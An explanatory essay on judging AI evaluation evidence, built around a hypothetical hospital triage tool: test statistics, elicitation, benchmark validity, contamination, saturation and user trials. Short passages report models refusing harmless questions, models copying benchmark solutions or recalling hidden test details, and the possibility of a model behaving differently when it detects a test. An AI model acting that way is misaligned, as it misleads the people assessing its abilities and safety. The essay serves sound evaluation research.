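A system that passes every test case may still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with a failure-free test at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n for large n (the "rule of three"). Passing 300 cases without a failure therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, while a claim of less than one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases. With one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the 1% claim would need roughly 475 cases.

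The upper bound on an error rate depends on the number of cases in which that error was possible. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 test patients were critically ill and the tool recognised all of them. The upper bound on the share of critically ill patients it misses is 3/60, or 5%, rather than 3/1,000, because the tool could not make this mistake on the other 940 patients. The team could add critical cases from older records, but it should report them separately, since the combined score would no longer reflect the department's normal mix of patients.

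### "No worse than the current system"

Sometimes nobody can say what the threshold should be. Lee and colleagues observe that AI systems often replace people or software that nobody formally certified, so developers argue that the new system is "no worse than" the old one. Since no test can show that two systems are exactly equal, a team can instead show non-inferiority, which means that the new system is worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

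Suppose the hospital will accept a loss of up to two percentage points. It runs both tools on the same 1,000 cases. The old one gets 925 right and the new one 920, a difference of −0.5 points. They agree on most cases, but there are 20 that only the new tool gets right (b) and 25 that only the old one gets right (c). The standard error of the difference is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(45 − 0.025) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0067

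The one-sided 95% lower bound is −0.005 − 1.645 × 0.0067, or about −1.6 points. This is within the margin, so the claim holds. If each tool had been tested on a separate set of 1,000 cases and had the same score as before, the bound would be about −2.5 points and the claim would fail. Miller recommends giving both systems the same questions because much of the chance variation in difficulty then cancels out.

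A common mistake is to run a small test, find "no significant difference", and report that the new system is just as good. Suppose a hospital tests two tools on 100 cases. The old tool gets 93 right and the new one gets 90, with 11 cases on which only one of them is right. The difference is not significant, but the lower confidence bound on it is about −8.4 points, so the new tool could be far worse than the hospital would accept. A non-inferiority test avoids this mistake because having too little data makes the claim harder to support.

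The margin depends on how much harm the hospital would tolerate in exchange for whatever else the new tool offers, such as speed, so statistics alone cannot determine it. Margins also add up across updates. If a supplier releases five updates and each only has to score within two points of the previous version, the fifth could be almost ten points worse than the original without failing a test. Comparing every update with the original as well would catch this.

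### Average accuracy and consistency

Two tools can both be 92% accurate even if one gets the same 80 of 1,000 cases wrong every time and the other has an 8% chance of error on every case. Over four runs, the first would be right every time on 92% of cases, but the second on only about 72% (0.92⁴). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that this difference matters in practice because a team can work around failures that always occur on the same identifiable tasks.

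*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times, without tools. The same six answers can yield very different scores depending on the measure. For example, a question answered correctly five times out of six scores 83% if the results are averaged, but zero if all six answers must be correct.

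| Measure | What has to happen | Score for 5 right out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | One try is right | 83% |
| pass@4 | At least one of four tries is right | 100% |
| pass^4 | All four tries are right | 33% |

The figure is 33% because only five of the 15 ways to pick four answers out of six leave out the wrong one. The benchmark's main measure requires four correct tries on each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in all. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on this measure.

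Most of that drop comes from combining several questions. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct tries at one question, the same five models still scored between 94% and 98%. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 93.8% of questions correctly on all four tries. At that rate, it would be expected to pass 77.4% of families if the four questions in each were unrelated (0.938⁴), and it passed 80.5%. A consistency claim therefore must state how many answers have to be correct. The 86% is a fair figure for someone who needs 16 correct answers in a row, but it greatly overstates the risk of error on any one answer.

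Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. For the triage tool, consistent failures call for a warning about certain patients, while intermittent failures might justify running each case several times and sending disagreements to a nurse.

None of these scores estimates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel got wrong. The human results are biased in the opposite direction, because the researchers discarded any original question that fewer than three of four people could solve. People answered 90.8% of the remaining originals correctly. The researchers also didn't ask anyone the same question more than once. Although 98% is higher than 91%, these figures can't establish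 that the best models are no worse than people at such tasks.

### What the documentation has to contain

A reviewer who sees only "92%" cannot repeat any of these checks. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES built on the draft in July, giving more detail on what testers should record but leaving the interpretation of results out of scope.

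The table lists what a threshold claim needs. The scores for named models come from Kelly and colleagues, and the triage figures are invented.

| Item | What to record | How leaving it out can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | Exact release and any subset used | A quality check removed 115 of 251 question families from *Humanity's First Exam*, so scores from before and after it would describe different tests |
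| System version and settings | Model, provider, reasoning effort, safeguards | Gemini 4 Argon scored 88.7% with low reasoning effort and 94.1% with high |
| Prompts | Full wording, and which cases the team used to refine it | Refining the prompt on the test cases raises the score without making the tool better on new ones |
| Tools | Search, code execution, internet access | A model with internet access may look up the answers |
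| Attempts | Number of tries and how the team combined them | Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 84% on one try, 91% when one success in four was enough, and 76% when all four had to be right |
| Scoring | Answer key, grader, and checks of the grader against people | Accepting answers one urgency level too high could turn 88% into 92% |
| Exclusions | Every case left out, with the reason | If the tool gets 890 of 1,000 right and gives no answer to 30, dropping those 30 turns 89% into 91.8% |
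| Who ran the test | Developer or outside party, and who paid | A developer that ran several tests may publish only the best |

Exclusions deserve particular suspicion because they can look like routine data cleaning. In the invented example, removing 30 blank answers raises the lower bound to 0.902, so a tool that should have failed outright passes. The blank answers matter because a patient still needs an urgency level when the software returns nothing. Kelly and colleagues faced a real case of this choice when Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries. They counted refusals as failures, because they held that a model shouldn't refuse harmless questions, and also published the alternative. Counting refusals and technical failures as correct would have raised the model's score on the 16-answer measure from 63.0% to 67.4%.

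When another AI model marks the answers, the scoring needs its own evidence. NAAIMES advises checking the grader against human judgements on a representative sample. Kelly and colleagues used one model as the grader and a second to review the answers marked wrong. The second model flagged about 3% of those answers as possibly right. An error of that size would hardly affect a score of 92%, but it could determine whether a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 holds.

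Published results rarely include the information needed to run the test again. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each reported the minimum needed to do so. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one required item. The minimum was low. For ordinary tests it was only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length, so a result could meet it without disclosing the prompt. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to the same collection, describes the rest as having "complete setup documentation", which overstates what meeting the minimum shows.

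Developers documented their tests less well than outsiders did. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported, outside testers supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic items and developers supplied none. Second reports were rare, as 98.2% of all pairs had only one reporter. In 181 groups of results where several organisations had published the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94. Among all pairs with more than one reporter, a broader set, only 7.2% had such gaps. Reuel and colleagues did not allow for sampling error, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance, but a 5% gap is enough to move a score of 92% below the hospital's threshold.

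Independent testing prevents the developer from choosing what to publish, and it can keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST launched a programme in 2026 that tests models on data withheld from them beforehand. An outside tester can still use a poor prompt or the wrong settings, so the rest of the table still applies.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

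A clumsy prompt makes it harder for a team to support a claim that its tool is at least 90% accurate, but easier to support a claim that the tool *cannot* do something. Suppose the hospital claims that nobody can get the triage tool to reveal another patient's records. If staff send it 300 requests and it reveals nothing, then by the rule of three, fewer than about 1% of similar requests would succeed. But that estimate requires a random sample of requests, and an attacker keeps changing the wording until one works.

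A claim of inability therefore needs evidence of a serious attempt to make the model succeed. This is called capability elicitation, and testers may rewrite the instructions, allow more reasoning, add tools or give the model more attempts. The settings alone can have a large effect. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 55% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on one try with reasoning set to minimal, and 84% with high effort. The choice of measure also matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, got all 16 answers right in only 18.6% of families, but at least one right in 98.8%. It is too unreliable to depend on for these tasks, but it would be false to claim that it can't do them. If one success is enough to cause harm, the relevant score is the chance of at least one success over as many tries as an attacker could make.

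Refusals can also give false reassurance. A model that declines a request may be able to fulfil it, so a test with the safeguards switched on supports a claim about the safeguards rather than about the model's ability. NAAIMES asks testers to record whether the safeguards were on and to describe any attempts to get round them. It also recommends reading the transcripts of failed tasks, because a refusal, a misunderstood instruction or an answer in the wrong format can be mistaken for a lack of ability. Some providers serve a model in a degraded form, which testers may detect by comparing their first results with published scores. A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Testers can search its written reasoning for signs of this, but finding none does not rule it out.

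Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported result. NAAIMES suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70% to 80% of the remaining material, and keeping 20% to 30% unseen for the final test. A hospital with 1,000 cases would then have only 200 to 300 for the final test, and the tool could again score 92% without supporting the claim. NAAIMES treats these shares as a rule of thumb, and a team with a large collection can tune on a smaller part of it.

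Testers can never prove that they have found a model's best performance, but they can show how the score changed as they tried harder. On the 16-answer measure, Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 63.1% to 80.5% when Kelly and colleagues increased its reasoning effort, so a test at the lower setting would have been poor evidence of its limits. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both settings, which suggests that more reasoning alone would not have helped it, though better tools or further training might. The team should therefore report the methods, number of attempts and budget behind an inability claim, and reopen the claim when someone finds a better method.

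## Whether a benchmark measures what the claim says

Suppose the triage tool answers 920 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on emergency medicine correctly. The team has recorded every setting, and the lower confidence bound is above 90%. This supports a claim about how well the tool answers such questions, but the hospital wants to know how well it sorts patients. Whether the score is evidence of that depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure.

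### From phenomenon to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarking as a chain with four parts: the phenomenon, which is the ability the designers care about; a task that stands in for it; a metric that scores the task; and a claim based on the scores. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to give short answers to word problems. The metric is exact match, which means an answer counts as correct only if it is identical to the one in the answer key.

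Each link in this chain can fail. A word problem tests reading as well as reasoning, as GSM8K's designers acknowledge. It also tests arithmetic, so a model that reasons correctly but multiplies incorrectly gets no credit. The designers gave their own model a calculator, but other testers might not. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 for the scoring program to evaluate. Exact-match scoring also gives full credit for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

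Whether a benchmark score supports a claim depends on how broad the claim is. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics questions. They are less satisfied with it as evidence of logical reasoning in general, because its designers never explain how answering these questions relates to reasoning more broadly.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for qualities they cannot measure directly, such as personality. They distinguish several kinds of evidence for it.

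| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example for a triage benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks relevant | Emergency nurses agree that the cases resemble triage |
| Content | The tasks cover every important part of the phenomenon | The cases include injuries and mental health crises as well as chest pain |
| Predictive | Scores predict later performance | Tools with higher scores make fewer errors in the department |
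| Convergent | Scores correlate with other tests of the same thing | Tools that do well on this benchmark do well on other triage tests |
| Discriminant | Scores correlate less with tests of different things | Scores follow other triage tests more closely than they follow general knowledge tests |

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers to find out how designers handle these problems. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed them to 522 based on their titles and abstracts. Twenty-nine experts then read these, kept the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

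"Measuring What Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks" reports that 78.2% of the papers it reviewed defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

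The appendix qualifies two of the review's figures. It counts 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, which would put the contested share slightly above half. The main text also reports that 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. According to the appendix, most of these were benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic themselves, and only 23 papers, about 5%, made an actual comparison. This is worrying for anyone writing an assurance case, because such comparisons are among the best available evidence of predictive validity.

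The reviewers judged that 435 papers kept their claims within the scope of their own definitions and that 18 did not. By this measure, benchmark designers rarely overclaim, though it is easy to keep a claim within the scope of a vague definition.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Choose tasks that represent it.
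4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for models having seen the test during training.
6. Compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity.

The second recommendation matters because 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model. If the triage tool has to return its urgency level in a particular file format, the team could test the formatting separately and allow retries. Bean and colleagues illustrate the third with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use convenient numbers, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle awkward ones. If an error analysis showed that the triage tool mostly fails on notes full of abbreviations, the benchmark would partly be measuring knowledge of abbreviations. Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark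 to meet every recommendation, but they ask designers to publish a completed checklist with a reason for each item skipped, which a hospital could use in its assurance case.

The percentages in the review are rough. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers and gave the same answers 68.1% of the time on average. Agreement was lower on several of the questions behind the main findings, including whether a paper offered evidence of validity (53.7%), whether a definition was contested (48.8%), and how closely the tasks resembled real use (31.7%). Reviewers also agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defined its phenomenon at all, a yes-or-no question on which random guessing would produce about 50% agreement. The review relies on a single reviewer for most papers. Some conclusions would still hold if the percentages were far off. If the true share of benchmarks with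 complete real-world tasks were twice the reported figure, it would still be under 20%.

The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as GSM8K. Most importantly, it records what designers wrote about validity, not whether their benchmarks are valid. A hospital cannot use the 53.4% figure to judge any particular test.

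### An attempt to measure construct validity

Convergent and discriminant validity are about correlations, so researchers can look for them in a large table of scores. If two mathematics benchmarks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. If both correlate just as strongly with a geography quiz, they may be measuring something more general. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by one of the review's authors, starts from a standard tool for analysing such patterns, the latent factor model:

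x = Lf + e

Here x is a list of one model's scores, f is a list of its underlying abilities, L gives how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e covers errors specific to each test, such as those caused by confusing wording. If the mathematics benchmarks are valid, L should show that they depend strongly on one ability and that the geography quiz depends on it only weakly.

Language models add a complication, because larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. What looks like a general ability may just be size. Kearns therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which abilities depend partly on size:

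B = L[w log n] + E

B contains all the models' scores, n contains their sizes, and w is the effect of size on each ability. The error term E allows models of equal size to differ. Kearns also transforms the scores to reflect an S-shaped relationship, in which performance starts at the level of guessing, rises with ability and levels off near 100%.

The data came from a public leaderboard and covered 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks ranging from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm. In the ordinary factor model, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tests had in common. In the structured model, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant ability was a proxy for size. This is doubtful, because a version with the S-shaped transformation but no information about size gave almost the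 same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation seems to have broken up the dominant ability.

Adding size improved the model on two standard criteria that balance fit against complexity, although it made the fit slightly worse. Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict the highest scores on a subtask left out of the original analysis. The structured model had a lower error than an earlier method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and its average error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the earlier method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

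Kearns presents the model as the first viable way to quantify construct validity, but on these results it is at most promising. The analysis was exploratory, so Kearns interpreted the abilities after the software had identified them. All 19 subtasks came from one multiple-choice collection, and a shared format can produce correlations. The method also needs scores from many models, so it cannot validate a test that only one triage tool has taken. It could help a hospital check whether several tests that suppliers say measure "clinical reasoning" have anything specific in common. The hospital would need other evidence that the scores predict performance with patients.

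### Test items seen in training

A correct answer is weaker evidence of ability if the question and its solution were in the model's training data. This problem, called contamination, is hard to avoid when a benchmark uses public material.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 real problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before the repair, and hidden tests check whether the model's repair works. The original repairs are public, so developers may unintentionally train their models on them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this, in which the company used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description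 for some problems.

OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter with a specific name that the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included that name and the software version that introduced the parameter.

Some of these tasks were so hard because their tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these because it lacked inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Near that limit, a further gain may come more from having seen the answers than from programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for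 this reason. It did not publish an estimate of how many points contamination had added, so its findings undermine claims based on small improvements but not the claim that these models can repair software.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that on 8 July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the tasks. In one, AI agents and a human researcher judged 200 tasks broken. In the other, experienced engineers judged 249 broken. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some of those passes may have been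 deserved, but some tests accepted incomplete repairs.

Models can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Keeping the questions out of training data would not have prevented the copying. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

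Bean and colleagues advise designers to keep some questions unpublished and to mark the rest with a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. A hospital's own records are less likely than a public benchmark to be in the training data, but the supplier may have trained the tool on them under a data-sharing agreement. The simplest precaution is to test the tool on patients who arrived after the supplier finished training that version.

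### Benchmark saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates them or shows their limits. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, is a current example. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90 on it, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score. The Indian models in the comparison did best on MMLU and on MATH-500, a mathematics test that the same developers had also stopped reporting. A buyer therefore could not compare the Indian models with GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on their strongest tests. The paper cautions that developers may also omit a score because of cost or marketing, so a missing score does not prove saturation.

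Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. They define saturation by two conditions: the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnant. Their index compares the best score with the fifth-best:

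R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means that the gap between the top five models is small compared with the noise in their scores. Because the formula uses the best observed score as the ceiling, the index can be near 1 whether the models have mastered the benchmark or are all stuck at 40%.

The count of 29 also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise. They use the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top five scores on a 1,000-question test range from 93% to 95%, their method gives an index of 0.89, which they classify as high. Using all 1,000 questions would give 0.03, which they classify as low. When they tried the full number on their own data, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although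 the order from most to least saturated changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that private test data does not protect a benchmark from saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. They also find less saturation in benchmarks with more questions. This is partly a result of how they calculate their saturation index, because they assume that larger tests have less noise.

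How much saturation matters depends on the claim. If a hospital needs at least 90% accuracy and five tools all score 97% on a valid test, each meets the threshold, and the high scores may mean that the tools have mastered the task. But the hospital can't use the test to choose the best tool. Saturation is most damaging to claims about what a model cannot do. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test of dangerous abilities, the test cannot show the limits of those abilities, so the developer needs a harder test or another kind of evidence, such as the judgement of its own staff.

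A near-perfect score can also hide failures. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), researchers often retire a benchmark when scores reach about 90% to 95% and attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the answer key. In most of the benchmarks that the paper examined, answer-key mistakes and similar flaws did explain more than half of the apparent failures, but other failures were real, including some on types of question that leading models consistently got wrong. The paper therefore proposes "platinum" benchmarks, which experts have cleaned so carefully that a score of 100% is possible. A hospital without such a benchmark should at least check every apparent error before blaming the answer key.

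### A test population narrower than the claim

Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate, mainly to marketers and others who write for a general audience. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, challenged the claim and settled the case in August 2025.

The FTC's *Complaint*, issued with its final order, contains the test results. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half by people and half by ChatGPT, and it achieved 98.3% accuracy on academic text. Workado used that figure without testing the tool on the kind of text its customers submitted. The students had tested the model on such text, a mix of human and AI writing from outside academia, and had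 published the results. Its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado's advertisements also named Claude, Bard and GPT-4, none of which had supplied any training text.

The 98.3% was a real test result and might have supported a claim about research abstracts, but Workado used it to support a claim about a much wider range of texts. A hospital would make the same mistake if it tested its triage tool on adults and cited the score as evidence that the tool works for children.

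The FTC itself described one of the figures imprecisely. Its press release gives 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content and compares the tool to a coin toss. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, while its overall accuracy was 74.5%. A coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human-written texts. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly classified about 96% of the human ones. It would then have been poor at catching AI text but fairly unlikely to flag human writing, which is an important difference for a student accused of cheating.

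Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires it to have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how well its detectors work. The company must also keep records of why its test data suit the expected uses and how it avoided overlap between training and test data. In an assurance case, these reasons would form part of the warrant, but the order only requires Workado to keep them on file. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to publish a statement of the evidence, but the final order contains no such provision. The FTC also declined requests from two advocacy groups to require independent testing.

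### Where a benchmark is enough

Despite these problems, benchmarks have advantages over other kinds of evidence. A hospital can run 1,000 cases overnight, repeat the test after every update, and test every supplier's system on the same questions. Kearns points out that most benchmarks are public, so other people can reproduce the results. This openness also helps expose bad claims. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro task by task because the tasks were available, and the figures that discredited Workado's advertisement came from the students' published tests.

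These advantages are enough when the claim is close to what the benchmark tests, such as a claim that the tool meets a threshold on a fixed set of cases. A benchmark can also show whether an update has made the tool worse on those cases, because many flaws in the questions will affect both versions equally. Contamination is an exception, since the supplier may have trained only the newer version on the test.

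A benchmark can support a broader claim when its task is almost the same as the real one. If a company wants software to turn written requests into database queries, it can collect a representative sample of its employees' requests, run the resulting queries and check what they return. A benchmark of written triage cases is less like the real task, because the cases leave out whatever a nurse would notice by looking at the patient.

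Benchmarks are also good at ruling tools out. A tool that cannot sort complete, carefully written cases will probably also fail on hurried notes, unless its failures come from faulty tests or a formatting problem. The hospital can reject it without the expense of a user study. If a tool passes, the hospital still needs a user study before it can claim that clinicians make better decisions with the tool.

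## User studies as evidence of what people achieve with a system

Unlike a benchmark, a user study includes the people who use the system. Different study designs support different claims about the triage tool.

| Design | What participants do | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Usability test | Attempt typical tasks while researchers note where they get stuck | Clinicians can enter a patient's details and find the explanation without help |
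| Comprehension test | Answer questions about an output, or predict what the tool will do | Clinicians can identify the factors behind an urgency level |
| Randomised controlled trial | Make decisions under conditions that researchers assign by chance | Clinicians make fewer triage errors with the explanations than without them |

A usability test is usually small, because its purpose is to find problems. If three of eight clinicians can't find the explanation on the screen, the hospital knows enough to move it. If all eight find it, the hospital has learned much less, because up to 31% of clinicians could still fail to find it, by the same reasoning as for failure-free benchmark tests.

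A comprehension test shows whether clinicians can follow an explanation when asked to. On a busy shift, they may not read it, or may understand it and still accept a wrong urgency level. "Clinicians make fewer errors with the explanations" is a causal claim, so it needs a comparison with what would have happened without them.

### How a randomised trial supports a claim about cause

If the hospital switches the explanations on in March and triage errors fall in April, the explanations may have helped, but the end of flu season could also explain the drop. A control condition, in which people work without the thing under test during the same period, helps to separate these possibilities. If clinicians could choose whether to see explanations, the most careful ones, who would have made fewer errors anyway, might choose them. Random assignment prevents this, so any prior differences between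 the groups are due to chance, including differences nobody thought to measure.

The control group determines what a user study can show. Comparing a tool with the same tool minus its explanations measures the effect of the explanations, while comparing it with no tool measures the effect of the whole product. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested chatbots that help patients prepare for a medical appointment. In the Google Health app, some participants had a chatbot with a structured method, and the rest had one with minimal instructions. The trial can show which kind of chatbot works better, but not whether either works better than preparing with pen and paper, because every participant had a chatbot.

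Trials of AI also have their own problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, psychology and other fields, warns that people in the control group may use AI anyway or pick up its advice from colleagues. If clinicians on the same shift share a screen, the hospital should assign whole shifts to a condition rather than individuals. The paper also advises fixing the model version, because if the model were updated halfway through, the result would apply to a mixture of two versions.

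Participants nearly always know whether they have access to AI, and their hopes can affect how they work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an extreme example, a small randomised study in which all five participants were coauthors. AI helped them reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers faster. They acknowledged the risk of bias and published detailed logs of their sessions so that others could check their work.

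The team should also choose its main outcome in advance. If it measures ten unrelated outcomes and the explanations affect none of them, it still has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims.

A trial usually needs far more data than a usability test. Suppose clinicians make errors with 10% of patients, and the hospital hopes that explanations will reduce this to 7%. A standard formula gives the number of decisions it needs in each condition:

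n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, z₁ is 1.96 for the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. The formula gives about 1,350 decisions in each condition, or 2,290 at the 0.5% level. Both figures assume independent decisions. If each clinician makes 20 decisions, with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the design effect raises 1,350 to about 2,640, or 132 clinicians in each condition.

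Few emergency departments have that many clinicians. The hospital could instead have every clinician work in both conditions and randomly select which patients come with an explanation. This needs fewer clinicians because each one's results with explanations are compared with their own results without them. But clinicians who learn from the explanations may then do better without them too, so the study would underestimate the benefit.

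Random assignment does not improve external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks and settings outside the study. Even a well-run trial with students and written cases does not show whether its results hold for other people or tasks. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends that researchers state which people, tasks, setting and AI system their findings cover, much as an assurance case states the context in which a claim applies.

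### A trial of medical advice from chatbots

The hospital needs to know whether patients who use the triage tool at home choose the right kind of care. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this with general-purpose chatbots in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial of 1,298 adults in Britain published in *Nature Medicine*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about patients with everyday symptoms, whose causes ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

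Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios to the models, with no person involved.

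| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | About 43% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, a statistically significant difference. The table's 48% comes from this odds ratio. No chatbot group differed significantly from the controls in choosing a course of action, and the four groups together were right 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

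In a plain-language summary, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The result for naming conditions supports this, but the result for choosing care does not. With 600 answers per group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the trial could have missed a chatbot improving or worsening people's choices by several points.

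The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and people at identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing a course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one option. Tested without users, the models averaged 56.3% on this task, well below their 94.9% for conditions, so they were far from expert at triage on their own.

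Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where information was lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, although the same models had named one in more than 90% of cases when given the whole scenario. One reason was that people left out details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

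Participants also often failed to pick out the correct condition when a chatbot had suggested it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then gave as their own answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than the chatbots' rate.

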